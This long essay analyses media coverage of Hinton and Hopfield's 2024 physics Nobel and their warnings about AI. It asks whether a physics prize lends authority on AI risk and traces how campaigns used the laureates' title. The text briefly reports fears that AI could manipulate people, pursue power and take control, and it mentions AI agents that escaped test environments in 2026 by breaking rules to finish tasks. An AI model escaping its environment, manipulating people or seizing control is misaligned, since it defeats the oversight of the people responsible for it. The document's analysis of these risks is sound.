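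The table also includes three articles from December. *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech* (Hemmadi, 2024) appeared on the Canadian business site The Logic. The Bangladeshi news agency BSS published another, AFP's report of the 7 December press conference.

| Article | Events of | Where the warning first comes | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
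| ABC News (Associated Press) | 8 October | Opening | Loss of control |
| Reuters | 8 October | Opening | Loss of control |
| CGTN (AFP) | 8 October | Headline | Loss of control |
| BBC News | 8 October | Opening | Loss of control, then jobs and military use |
| Griffin (*Independent*) | 8 October | Headline | Extinction and loss of control |
| Popular Science | 8 October | Headline | Loss of control |
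| Science News | 8 October | Lower down | Misuse, bias and jobs, with loss of control as a disputed idea |
| Physics Today | 8 October | Lower down | Machines smarter than people |
| Hetzner (*Fortune*) | 8 October | Lower down, under a headline about Sam Altman | Loss of control and profit |
| BSS (AFP) | 7 December | Lower down, under a headline about regulation | Weapons, with loss of control near the end |
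| BetaKit | 10 December | Headline, as a criticism of companies | Misuse and loss of control |
| Hemmadi (The Logic) | 10 December | Headline | Loss of control in the headline, misuse in the opening |

The October articles focus mainly on loss of control, as Hinton's remarks that day did. Only the BBC article gives prominence to jobs, drawing on an interview he had given to the BBC programme *Newsnight* earlier in 2024. He said there that the British government would have to introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because the wealth from AI would go to the rich. BBC News also quoted his guess that there was an even chance that people would have to confront an AI "trying to take over" within five to 20 years. That figure is the chance of an attempt, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the chance that AI succeeds.

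These articles reported the warning that machines might become smarter than people and take control, but most gave little explanation of why a machine would do so. AFP included Hinton's point that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones. The Daily Beast's one-paragraph item, *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize*, mentioned the idea that an AI might set its own sub-goals.

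Of the nine October articles, only AFP's and Hetzner's reported that Hinton wanted more safety research, and only AFP's included his demand that governments make companies provide computing facilities. He made that demand at his press conference in the evening, too late for many of the first reports. Only Hetzner's article connected the warning to a California AI safety bill, which investors such as Marc Andreessen had lobbied against and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the month before.

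Science News was the only one of the nine outlets to tell readers that many researchers disagreed that AI was on a path to "world domination". It quoted Rebecca Willett, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, who was concerned about jobs, misinformation and people using AI maliciously "in the here and now". Reporters covering a prize on deadline tend to call people who know the winner, and Physics Today quoted one of Hinton's former doctoral students. Sceptics had to write their own pieces, as Paris Marx did in the column that Disconnect republished. The coverage therefore mostly left Hinton's warning unchallenged, perhaps more because of the occasion than out of any new respect for his argument.

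### The inventor who fears the invention

Many of the articles told the same story of a man who wins the world's most famous scientific prize for creating something that now frightens him. The story fits easily in a headline, and it gives readers a reason to believe the warning, since inventors normally praise their own work. Confino (2024) developed it furthest in his *Fortune* article, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*. He called Hinton both Prometheus, who gave people fire in Greek myth, and Cassandra, whose true prophecies nobody believed. He also compared Hinton with J. Robert Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein, who were troubled by the atomic bomb, and with Alfred Nobel, who was troubled by dynamite.

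Hinton's warnings were already familiar in 2023, when he left Google, and several journalists reused old material to report them. Confino quoted interviews that Hinton gave before the prize, and Hinton did not respond to his request for comment. One of the quotations, from the television programme *60 Minutes*, does describe how an AI might get its way: it could become very good at manipulating people because it would have read every novel and all of Machiavelli. The headlines of Griffin's article and the one in Popular Science were more alarming than anything new in the text. Griffin's headline recalled an earlier warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but the remarks he quoted from 8 October were about systems that "eventually take control". Popular Science quoted the words "end of people" without saying when Hinton had used them, and observed that his tone on the day was "markedly less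 pessimistic" than before.

The Daily Beast story also exaggerates Hinton's regret. Its headline describes a man "Who Regretted His Life's Work". As evidence, it cites his 2023 remark to the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. On 8 October 2024, however, he had said that he would do the same again and felt no guilt. Physics World printed the whole passage under the subheading "Two kinds of regret", but most other outlets shortened it.

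Popular Science was also misleading when it wrote that Hinton had won for "the very same technology he fears". The prize was for the Boltzmann machine, which researchers stopped using years ago, while he fears a future system far more capable than any chatbot of 2024. The two are only distantly related. The comparison with Oppenheimer is misleading for a different reason. The atomic bomb did what its makers had designed it to do, and people decided to drop it, so the comparison works well for misuse of AI but not for loss of control, which was Hinton's main worry.

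Journalists also described Hinton as a leading figure in a movement. AFP called him a "poster child for AI doomsayers", *MIT Technology Review* a "figurehead of doomerism" and Confino a "front man of alarm". A doomsayer predicts disaster, but Hinton kept saying that nobody knew what would happen. Unlike "laureate", such labels remind readers that he belongs to one side of a dispute, but they also make it easier to dismiss him without considering his reasons.

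### How much of Hopfield's reasoning reached readers

Reporters passed over Hopfield's name when he signed the pause letter in 2023. A year and a half later, AFP wrote an international story about his worries, and CGTN ran it under a headline calling him "unnerved" by technology he had helped create. This is the clearest change in coverage that the prize can explain, because little else had happened to make a retired physicist's views on AI newsworthy.

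AFP also reported his reasoning more fully than the other news organisations in the table. It included his complaint that nobody understands how modern AI systems work, his sentence about unwanted things "hidden in the works", and his reference to ice-nine. But it left out his explanation that a system of many simple parts can have properties nobody could guess from the parts, so his next point, that the "collective properties" may change once all the interactions are present, appeared without any account of what a collective property is. AFP's opening went a little beyond his quoted words by saying he warned of "possible catastrophe", though he had said that he was unnerved and worried, and that he did not know.

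The Associated Press added Hopfield's warning in stages. The early version of its story had no warning from him. The version on ABC News added a sentence in which he compared AI to work on viruses and nuclear energy. The Associated Press' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win Nobel Prize in physics* (2024), which Jamaica's *Gleaner* printed the next day, added that he had brought up *1984* and *Cat's Cradle*. It did not explain why a physicist in particular should worry.

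Science News printed the first step of his argument without the warning. It quoted him as saying at the same press conference that physics tries to understand how systems work, that systems are made of parts and that "these parts interact". The article used the quotation to help explain why a physicist had studied neural networks.

Reuters, the BBC, the *Independent*, Popular Science and Physics Today did not report Hopfield's worries. Timing was part of the reason. Griffin's article appeared at 3.46 p.m. in Britain, when it was still morning in Princeton and Hopfield had not yet held his press conference. But Physics Today updated its article at 6.53 p.m. on the American east coast, hours after he had spoken, and still did not mention his worries. Hinton was an easier subject, with a nickname, a dramatic resignation and a warning that fits into one sentence. Hopfield's argument takes several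 sentences to explain, and a shorter version sounds like general unease about technology.

### What else was news

The warnings competed for coverage with the question of whether the prize-winning work was physics, which mattered more to many scientists. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Who Developed the Building Blocks of Artificial Intelligence Win Nobel Prize* (2024) quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had told the *Guardian* that the choice was an interesting way of creating a Nobel Prize for computer science but "a bit of a stretch". Hall sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and could presumably have commented on the danger too, but the magazine quoted her only on the choice of field.

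Others defended the committee. In *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, Durrani (2024) admitted that Physics World had expected a prize for something like metamaterials or twisted graphene, but thought the committee was "perfectly right". Max Welling, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Science News that it was hard to think of a technology with a bigger impact on the methods of physics. In the specialist press, this dispute took up space that might have gone to the warnings, and it encouraged reporters to explain magnets and energy instead.

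A day after the physics announcement, Hassabis and Jumper of Google DeepMind won part of the chemistry prize for their work on proteins. Journalists now had a bigger story, the triumph of AI in science. Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024) and ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*, an Associated Press follow-up, both covered the prizes together. When the agency e-mailed Hinton about the two awards, he replied only, "Neural networks are the future."

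The follow-up was mostly about whether scientists now depend on the technology industry. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that very few companies had the computing power for such discoveries. Hassabis said he wanted to recreate Bell Labs, the industrial laboratory whose scientists won several Nobel Prizes. The article included one sentence on loss of control, and it did not connect the concentration of computing power in a few companies with Hinton's request for computing facilities.

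It did describe how Hinton celebrated. Hours after the announcement he drove a rented car to Google's headquarters, where former colleagues opened champagne and Ilya Sutskever was among the guests. The celebration is hard to reconcile with the story of an inventor tormented by his invention, but it fits Hinton's earlier statements that he felt no guilt and that Google had behaved responsibly.

Hinton's remark about Sutskever firing Sam Altman received its own coverage. Hetzner put it in the headline and left the call for research until the end. OpenAI responded in a statement to the Associated Press that it was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems". The quarrel may have drawn some attention away from the broader warning, but it also brought Hinton's complaint about companies to readers who might have skipped an article about AI safety. Without it, the October coverage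 would have contained very little about why he did not trust companies to protect people on their own.

### December and afterwards

Nobody seems to have counted the articles published in October or December, so any comparison of volume is rough. October's coverage was evidently very large. The University of Toronto listed stories in the *New York Times*, the BBC and the *Independent*, an item on Canada's main television news and the front pages of the *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail*. In December, two months after the prize was announced, Hinton's statements were still reported abroad, mostly through news agencies. BSS in Bangladesh and *Dawn* in Pakistan both ran AFP's account of the 7 December press conference. The banquet speech seems to have attracted more interest in Canada than elsewhere.

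Two accounts of the press conference differed widely. South Korea's Asia Business Daily opened with the laureates warning of an "uncontrollable" situation. AFP opened with regulation, then covered weapons, and mentioned loss of control only near the end, in a passage about Elon Musk. AFP reported that one of the two laureates (the wording leaves it unclear which) had talked with Musk about an "existential threat" from "inappropriate use of AI" and had found him concerned that AI might take control from humans. The passage mentioned misuse and loss of control together without distinguishing them, so a reader would have had trouble telling them apart.

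Canadian journalists also emphasised different parts of Hinton's banquet speech. BetaKit put his attack on "short-term profits" in its headline. Hemmadi took his headline from the last sentence, about science fiction, and his opening from the paragraph about surveillance and weapons. The Canadian Press, in a report on the radio station CJME's website, wrote mainly about a beaming Hinton and the hundred or so students and colleagues who watched the ceremony together in Toronto. It quoted the warning about digital beings in its last few paragraphs. Hemmadi described the prize as "another platform" for Hinton's warnings.

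Hinton was certainly in greater demand after the prize was announced. *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), published by the University of Toronto just before the ceremony, describes a "torrent of requests" for him to talk to the media, appear on podcasts and read academic papers. It also reports that strangers recognised him in the street and that a flight attendant announced over the intercom that he was on board. The university had an obvious interest in his fame and gave no figures for the requests, before or after the prize. Its account is good evidence that demand rose, but it does not show by how much, or how many of the callers wanted to hear about AI risk.

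In the same article Hinton said his fame would be useful when he talked about AI risks: "It will make people take me more seriously." On the day of the announcement he had told Adam Smith that the prize might help him persuade people that language models understand what they say. By December he was saying it would help with his warnings too. One early result was an invitation to join Nobel Peace Prize winners in a webinar about whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Hinton thought letting it decide was "a bad idea".

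On 26 July 2025, more than seven months after the Nobel banquet, the British entertainment site LADbible published *‘Godfather of AI’ shared chilling warning to world after winning Nobel prize* (Jones, 2025), an article about Hinton's banquet speech. Jones wrote that Hinton "has spoken out", as though he had only just done so, and that he seemed to regret all his work. She quoted at length his remarks on productivity and echo chambers, then summarised his warnings about surveillance, weapons, viruses and digital beings that people might be unable to control. She omitted his appeal to governments, his criticism of companies and his call for research, so the article didn't tell readers what he wanted people to do about the dangers.

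## Whether a physics prize makes a scientist an authority on AI risk

Hinton said in December 2024 that the prize would make people take him more seriously when he talked about AI risk. Whether they should is a question of epistemic authority, meaning whether others have reason to believe a claim because of who makes it. Most people cannot check for themselves the argument that humans could lose control of AI, so they have to decide how far to rely on Hinton and how far on the critics who think he is wrong.

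The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares a layperson faced with disagreeing experts to a juror who hears two witnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman also distinguishes real experts, who hold a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can work out true answers to new questions in it, from reputational experts, who are widely believed to be experts, rightly or wrongly. A Nobel Prize gives its winner an enormous reputation. It is also good evidence of real expertise, but only in what the judges examined.

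### Reasons to defer to Hinton

Hinton has worked on neural networks since the 1970s, so he has had ample opportunity to learn how they behave. After the prize, *The Hindu* asked in *AI's Cassandra moment* whether his assessment of the dangers should carry more weight than Elon Musk's. His view clearly should carry more weight on how networks learn.

Some of Hinton's alarm came directly from his research. A commenter on *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay about Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, recalled Hinton explaining in 2023 how he had become concerned about superintelligence. He had been working on a learning method inspired by the brain, and realised that backpropagation would be better. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, works backwards from the network's error to find out how to adjust each connection. A judgement that machines have a better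 learning method than brains is well within Hinton's field. It supports his claim that AI will surpass people, but not his claim that people may be unable to control it.

He had also been right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong. He told the University of Toronto that he could easily have given up many times and joined the mainstream. That record is a reason to hear him out when he disagrees with the majority again. But the essay's author suspects that the pioneers were right partly for the wrong reason. They chose neural networks because these resembled the brain, but the networks probably succeeded more because they represent data richly. A commenter replied that imitating a capable brain had led the pioneers to capable networks. Even if the commenter is right, they were right about a method, and that did not require any opinion about what companies, governments or machines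 would do decades later.

Another reason to trust Hinton is that he is warning about technology he helped invent, while inventors normally praise their inventions. One participant in the forum discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* (existential risk), which began when the prize was announced, cited his technical knowledge, his intelligence and his lack of any obvious personal stake in worrying people. They supposed that Hinton owned Google shares, so a cynic could accuse him of promoting his investments, but found the accusation unconvincing.

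Hinton gave up less by issuing the warning than a younger employee might have, because he was 75 and ready to retire. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, who had studied the harms of language models and lost her own job at Google, called it "a privilege" to be able to skip over present discrimination and worry about something farther off. Warnings also bring attention. Another participant in the forum discussion remembered Hinton saying that he gave media interviews partly because he liked seeing himself on television, though he may well have been joking. Speaking against one's interest is evidence of sincerity but doesn't show that the warning is correct.

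### What the physics judges could assess

The Nobel Committee for Physics honoured Hinton's work from the 1980s and his later part in deep learning. The prize is therefore strong evidence that he understands neural networks, which few people had doubted. The committee did not assess his warnings about AI, and the work it honoured was not forecasting or safety research.

Who judged the prize also matters. According to *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Goldman calls knowledge of who the experts in a field are "meta-expertise". Members of a physics committee have it for physics, but some physicists denied that the prize-winning work was physics. In Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*, the astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard guessed that the Nobel had "got hit by AI hype", and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said the research belonged to computer science.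 In *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics*, Hinton told Meyer (2024), "I am not a physicist."

Others defended the choice. The theoretical physicist Matt Strassler said the research belonged to physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience. Hopfield pointed out that his network draws on condensed matter physics, and said that people without a physicist's motivation "just don't tackle the class of problems", Fast Company Middle East reported.

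If Hinton's prizewinning work is really computer science, his expertise is closer to AI than a typical physics laureate's would be, but the judges were further from their own field when they assessed it. Andrew Ng, who thought the award well deserved, noted in *Nobel Prizes for AI!* (2024) that people outside AI chose the winners, whereas computer scientists choose the winners of the Turing Award. By that standard, the Turing Award, which both Hinton and LeCun have won, is the better guide to standing in AI.

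Hopfield's position is different because he argued as a physicist, warning about large systems with properties that nobody can guess from their parts. His argument is stronger if physics is a good way to study neural networks. Lenka Zdeborová, who works on the statistical physics of computation, told Scientific American that machine learning needs a physicist's way of thinking. Her view supports Hopfield's call to understand these systems, but it does not make his fears more likely to come true.

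Some critics thought the committee had honoured the wrong people. Marcus wrote that the citation seemed to credit Hinton with inventing backpropagation, which Paul Werbos had developed in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Fortune (2024) reported a broader complaint from Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, that the prize overlooked Werbos and Shun-Ichi Amari. Marcus's objection is mostly mistaken, because the official citation does not mention backpropagation. In an explanation published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the committee wrote that Hinton and two colleagues had "reinvented" a scheme already used by others. The committee also cited papers by Werbos and Amari.

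A person who rediscovers a method can understand it as well as the person who found it first, so being first matters very little for authority, though it matters a great deal for a prize. But Marcus also quoted a longtime defender of Hinton who agreed that the committee did not know the history of neural networks very well. If so, the committee's choice is a poor guide to how AI researchers rank.

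### What one extra prize adds

Hinton is much harder to compare with LeCun than with Musk. He and LeCun shared a Turing Award, and the Nobel committee credited LeCun and Bengio with advancing the networks that American banks used to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. Suppose someone knows only that Hinton considers loss of control a serious danger and that LeCun does not. Simple arithmetic shows how much weight Hinton's Nobel should add to his view.

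Say this person starts with even odds that the danger is serious, and assumes that each man would be right about such a question 70 per cent of the time. Each opinion multiplies the odds by the chance of hearing it if the danger is serious, divided by the chance of hearing it if the danger is not:

Hinton (serious): 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 7/3

LeCun (not serious): 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7

These multiply to 1, so the odds are still even. The Nobel changes the result only if it is a reason to think Hinton more reliable on this question. It honoured research that experts had known about for decades, including when he and LeCun received the Turing Award, so treating the prize as further evidence largely counts the same achievements twice. Even if the prize raised Hinton's reliability to 75 per cent, a generous allowance, the odds would rise only to 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, a probability of about 56 per cent.

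The view of a third pioneer, Bengio, would matter more than the prize. He sides with Hinton, and VentureBeat reported that in 2023 the two joined 22 other experts in a public appeal. If Bengio is also right 70 per cent of the time and reached his view independently, the probability that Hinton is right rises from 50 to 70 per cent without any Nobel Prize, but it would not rise at all if Bengio were repeating Hinton's view.

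The weak point of this calculation is the 70 per cent, because nobody has a record of correct predictions about machines more intelligent than people. No such machines have existed. The essay on the pioneers concludes that this subject has no real experts, at least not in the way that physicists were experts on what an atomic bomb could do. If each man is right only half the time, both fractions equal 1 and neither opinion is evidence.

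The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI, cites Hinton as a Nobel laureate but acknowledges that LeCun and Ng disagree. Its page *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* recommends looking at the arguments on each side. According to the same page, Hinton's "independent personal assessment" puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent, far more than the 10 to 20 per cent he usually gives. The word "independent" suggests that the higher estimate leaves out other people's opinions. If so, Hinton gives his peers' judgement a good deal of weight, and people who quote only the higher figure rely on his own judgement more than he does.

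### "Nobel disease"

Some Nobel laureates have been badly wrong outside their fields. Sceptics jokingly call this "Nobel disease", a term The Skeptic's Dictionary traces to a blog by the physician David Gorski. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2021) describes seven cases in detail. Linus Pauling, who won the chemistry prize for his work on chemical bonds, claimed that vitamin C could cure cancer. He and a colleague gave 10 grams a day to 100 patients with advanced cancer and reported that these patients lived three to four times as long as 1,000 others. But the two groups differed in age and stage of disease, and three later trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. Pauling dismissed the results. Luc Montagnier, who shared a prize for the discovery of HIV, later claimed that diluted DNA emits electromagnetic waves and that vaccines cause autism.

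Hinton's warning does not fit the description of Nobel disease. Lilienfeld and colleagues count a belief as a weird idea only if it is highly implausible, rests mostly on anecdotes, and is rejected by virtually all experts. Most of the AI researchers in Field's survey thought their colleagues should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Hinton had also been giving his warning for well over a year before he won the prize, so winning cannot have caused it.

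Lilienfeld and colleagues say that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to odd beliefs than other scientists. Hansson (2020, in Swedish) calculated that the listed cases make up 2.7 per cent of laureates, which is not especially high given how common such ideas are in society. He took the cases as evidence that laureates are not immune to these ideas.

Skill in one subject often fails to carry over to another, so a laureate's claims outside their field still call for care. Hinton's warning is partly about how networks learn, which he knows as well as anyone, and partly about how companies compete and what governments will agree to, which he has not studied professionally. A listener can reasonably trust him more on the first part. Other laureates have been drawn to questions outside their expertise before. *Nobel disease*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes the economist Milton Friedman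 complaining that after his prize people asked him even about a cure for the common cold. He called the attention "flattering, but also corrupting".

Admirers can make the problem worse. Lilienfeld and colleagues suggest that once a scientist becomes a guru, followers may uncritically accept what the scientist says. Something like this may have happened to Hinton when he made his most famous mistake, eight years before his Nobel.

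### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, though he added that it might take ten. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that Bengio and Rich Sutton, another AI pioneer, were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected.

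Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete has not come true. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 per cent from 2016 to 2025, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

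In May 2025 Hinton admitted to the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defence has some merit. AI tools now help to read scans, and the Nobel committee cited a randomised study in which machine learning clearly improved breast cancer detection. But Hinton had also advised that radiologists should no longer be trained, and machines that read images don't justify that advice, because radiologists do other work too.

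Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that radiologists kept their jobs partly because they also consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI also made scans cheaper and faster, which helped to increase demand, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton could therefore have been wrong about the profession even if he was right about the software.

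The advice could also do harm. Shortly after the Nobel announcement, a trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that at least a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions. The trainee wrote that it takes ten or eleven years after college to qualify fully, so a student who began in 2016 would be finishing about now, during a shortage.

The episode is a good reason not to accept the dates Hinton predicts on his word. It is weaker evidence that he exaggerates danger, because he has been wrong in both directions. As late as 2021, he thought a robot takeover was very distant. His critics have had trouble with forecasts too. Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which opened with the failed prediction about radiologists, appeared in Nautilus in 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

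Hinton's reasoning about radiologists also resembles a step in his argument about loss of control. In 2016 he reasoned from what a machine could do to what would happen in hospitals, and left out laws, insurers and radiologists' other tasks. Someone who reasons from "AI will be more intelligent than people" to "AI will take control" may be leaving out similar obstacles. Such obstacles would offer less protection, though, against an AI that could get around them. A hospital's software can read a scan only if the hospital lets it, whereas Hinton fears systems that would not need permission.

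### Worth examining or true

The forum discussion began when a puzzled participant asked why so many people who worry about AI cared what Hinton thought. Neither Hinton nor LeCun had changed this participant's own mind much. One reply called Hinton "the ultimate appeal-to-authority", now that he had both the Turing Award and the Nobel. Its writer admitted that this was not a very rational argument, but thought it even less rational to dismiss an idea because it had low status. Another participant said that Hinton's concern was better evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly" than that the worry "is correct".

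A warning needs much less support to justify an investigation than to justify drastic action. If a mechanic reports a strange noise in an aircraft engine, the airline inspects the engine without first deciding that the mechanic is right. The inspection is worth its cost even if such noises are harmless nineteen times in twenty. The airline would need to know much more before grounding its whole fleet for a year. Hinton's word is a good enough reason to fund research on how people can keep control of AI. It is not enough to justify a ban on superintelligence, which would do a lot of harm if he were wrong, so anyone who wants a ban has to defend the argument itself. His advice about radiologists failed by this standard, since he relied on a forecast to recommend an expensive step that would be slow to reverse.

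Hinton's claims about the risk have sometimes been modest. In an interview that Fortune reported, he said the chance of AI taking over was very likely between 1 and 99 per cent, and that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that. LeCun probably would not, but someone would have to be very sure that LeCun is right to think the question not worth studying.

The drawback of this modest use of authority is that nearly any claim from a famous scientist can qualify as worth examining, including Pauling's about vitamin C. Doctors settled his claim by running trials. No single experiment could settle whether AI will take over, so Hinton's warning could remain "worth examining" for decades. Researchers can avoid this by testing smaller claims, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off, and by giving Hinton's reputation less weight as the results come in.

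Hinton's standing as a pioneer of deep learning was already sufficient reason to look into his warning in 2023, before he won the Nobel. The prize mainly adds to his credibility with people who had never heard of his earlier Turing Award.

### Radium and penicillin

At least two earlier laureates used their Nobel lectures to warn about the discoveries that had won them the prize. Pierre Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with his wife Marie and Henri Becquerel for their research on radioactivity. According to the American Institute of Physics, he gave his lecture in June 1905 for both himself and Marie, as custom required.

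Curie (1905), in *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, gave a practical warning about handling radium and, within a few sentences, a quite different one about its misuse. A person who carries a small glass tube of radium salt in a pocket for a few hours feels nothing, but about fifteen days later the skin reddens and then develops a sore that is very hard to heal. Longer exposure could cause paralysis and death, so people should transport radium in a thick lead box. Curie also said that radium might become very dangerous "in criminal hands", and he wondered whether humanity was ready to profit from knowing nature's secrets. He compared radium with Nobel's explosives, which had helped people do wonderful work but also served "great criminals" who led nations into war. He concluded that new discoveries would do more good than harm.

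His warning about burns concerned a substance he had helped discover and an effect people could already observe. It proved correct, and in the 1920s American factory workers who had painted watch dials with radium fell ill and died. Doctors also used the radiation to treat patients, and the *Award ceremony speech* for Marie Curie's 1911 chemistry prize reported the most promising results against cancerous growths and lupus.

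Curie's worry about criminals was much further from his research, and vaguer. He could not have predicted the atomic bomb from what he knew about radium, because the bomb depended on nuclear fission, which scientists discovered only in 1938. People still often read his worry as a prophecy of the bomb. His standing as a physicist was a good reason to use the lead box, but it was little help in judging whether humanity would use radioactivity wisely. Curie also appears on Lilienfeld and colleagues' list of laureates with weird ideas, because he attended seances and hoped that research into the paranormal might answer questions about magnetism. He was right about radium burns and wrong about mediums, so a general verdict on his authority would have been useless.

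Alexander Fleming's warning was closer still to his prize-winning work. He shared the 1945 medicine prize for penicillin, and near the end of his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), he said that a dose too small to kill bacteria could be dangerous because it could make them resistant to the drug. Scientists could easily produce this resistance in the laboratory, he explained, and it had occasionally happened in the body. He illustrated his advice, "If you use penicillin, use enough," with an imagined Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. Mr X then infects his wife with the resistant bacteria, and she gets pneumonia and dies because the penicillin fails.

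ReAct, an organisation that works on antibiotic resistance, dates the first observed case of penicillin resistance to 1947, two years after Fleming's lecture. But Fleming said that cases had already occurred in patients, so he was describing a known problem that he expected to grow. It did grow, and ReAct (2025) describes resistance as a threat to modern medicine.

Both lectures are famous partly because events bore them out, so they cannot show how often laureates' warnings come true. They do show what can make a warning convincing apart from the speaker's fame. Fleming described a mechanism that other scientists could reproduce in a dish and a remedy that patients could follow. In December 2024 Hinton described a mechanism, the pursuit of power as a step towards other goals, but he had little experimental evidence for it and no remedy, as he readily admitted. The machines he feared were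 also very different from the Boltzmann machine, whereas Fleming was talking about penicillin itself. The AI agents that escaped from their test environments in 2026 made Hinton's warning somewhat more like Fleming's, because engineers can now study real cases of systems breaking rules to complete a task, though not yet of systems that people cannot stop.

Fleming's experience also suggests that authority has limits even when the expert is right. He proposed penicillin as a treatment in 1929 and mentioned it again in later papers, but "few people paid any attention" until Ernst Chain and Howard Florey concentrated the drug about ten years later. Resistance spread even though by 1945 he had a Nobel Prize, a simple rule and laboratory evidence that anyone could repeat.

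## How campaigns and politicians used the laureates' standing in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners began using the laureates' new standing two days after the announcement. Over the next two years, appeals for rules on AI came to use the title "Nobel laureate" regularly, as did organisers and reporters when they introduced Hinton. Tracing a government decision to either laureate is much harder, because politicians seldom say whose warning persuaded them, and by the autumn of 2026 they had many other reasons to worry about AI.

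### The first use of the title

In his statement of 10 October 2024, Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, praised the laureates' research and wrote that, "just as importantly", they had been critical in sounding the alarm about AI. The Nobel committee had honoured only the research. The institute itself judged the warnings equally important, though a hurried reader could have thought the award recognised them too.

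Aguirre cited two events from 2023, Hopfield signing the institute's pause letter and Hinton leaving Google. He did not cite the reasoning Hopfield had explained at Princeton two days earlier. He also discussed the chemistry prize, writing that AlphaFold showed what people could gain from AI built for a specific problem, without companies racing to deploy powerful systems they do not understand. He congratulated Hassabis but did not mention that Hassabis ran one of the companies in that race.

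Other campaigners attached the Nobel title to old remarks. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, quotes Hinton on its website as saying "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further", and labels him "Nobel Prize winner & 'Godfather of AI'". He introduced the remark by saying that he "now" took existential risk seriously, so it probably dates from 2023, when he had just changed his mind. In those same weeks he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", which the site does not mention.

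### Hopfield and the call for red lines

Hopfield has said much less in public since the prize. In July 2025 he appeared in Nobel Prize Conversations' *John Hopfield* (2025), a podcast that Adam Smith recorded at the cottage in Selborne. They discussed how chemists and physicists might work together more closely, and the future of AI. The programme's summary mentions his "greatest fears" about AI but doesn't describe them. He told Smith that he had never been part of the gang and was "a one-man band playing little tunes".

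Hopfield did sign another appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which three organisations, among them the French Center for AI Safety, launched on 22 September 2025, at the start of the United Nations General Assembly's session. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. By July 2026 the campaign's website listed Hopfield as "Nobel Laureate in Physics". The pause letter had listed him as "inventor of associative neural networks", a description that means little outside the field. It is unclear whether he signed at the launch or later. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), put the number of laureates at ten and named four, including Hinton but not Hopfield.

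The organisers mentioned Nobel laureates in the title of that release, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the peace prize, announced the call at the UN. News agencies repeated the label. *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), the Malaysian newspaper The Star's version of an AFP report, mentions Nobel Prize winners in its first sentence and gives the figure of ten in its second.

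On their website, the organisers later claimed 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, which is a little generous. Among the signatories displayed there, nine have won a Nobel Prize themselves and three more have only a Turing Award. The total reaches 15 if it includes three people whose organisations won the peace prize, such as a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog. Most of the nine did not win for anything related to AI. Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu are economists, and Jennifer Doudna helped invent a gene-editing tool. Their expertise has some relevance to a treaty, since economists study why countries break agreements, but it is little help in judging whether a machine might escape human control. The organisers presented this breadth as an advance because it suggested that concern had spread beyond AI scientists.

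Signatories did not have to share Hinton's view of AI either. Gary Marcus, who thinks Hinton is wrong about what language models understand, also signed. The organisers gave examples of red lines, including a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but left the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

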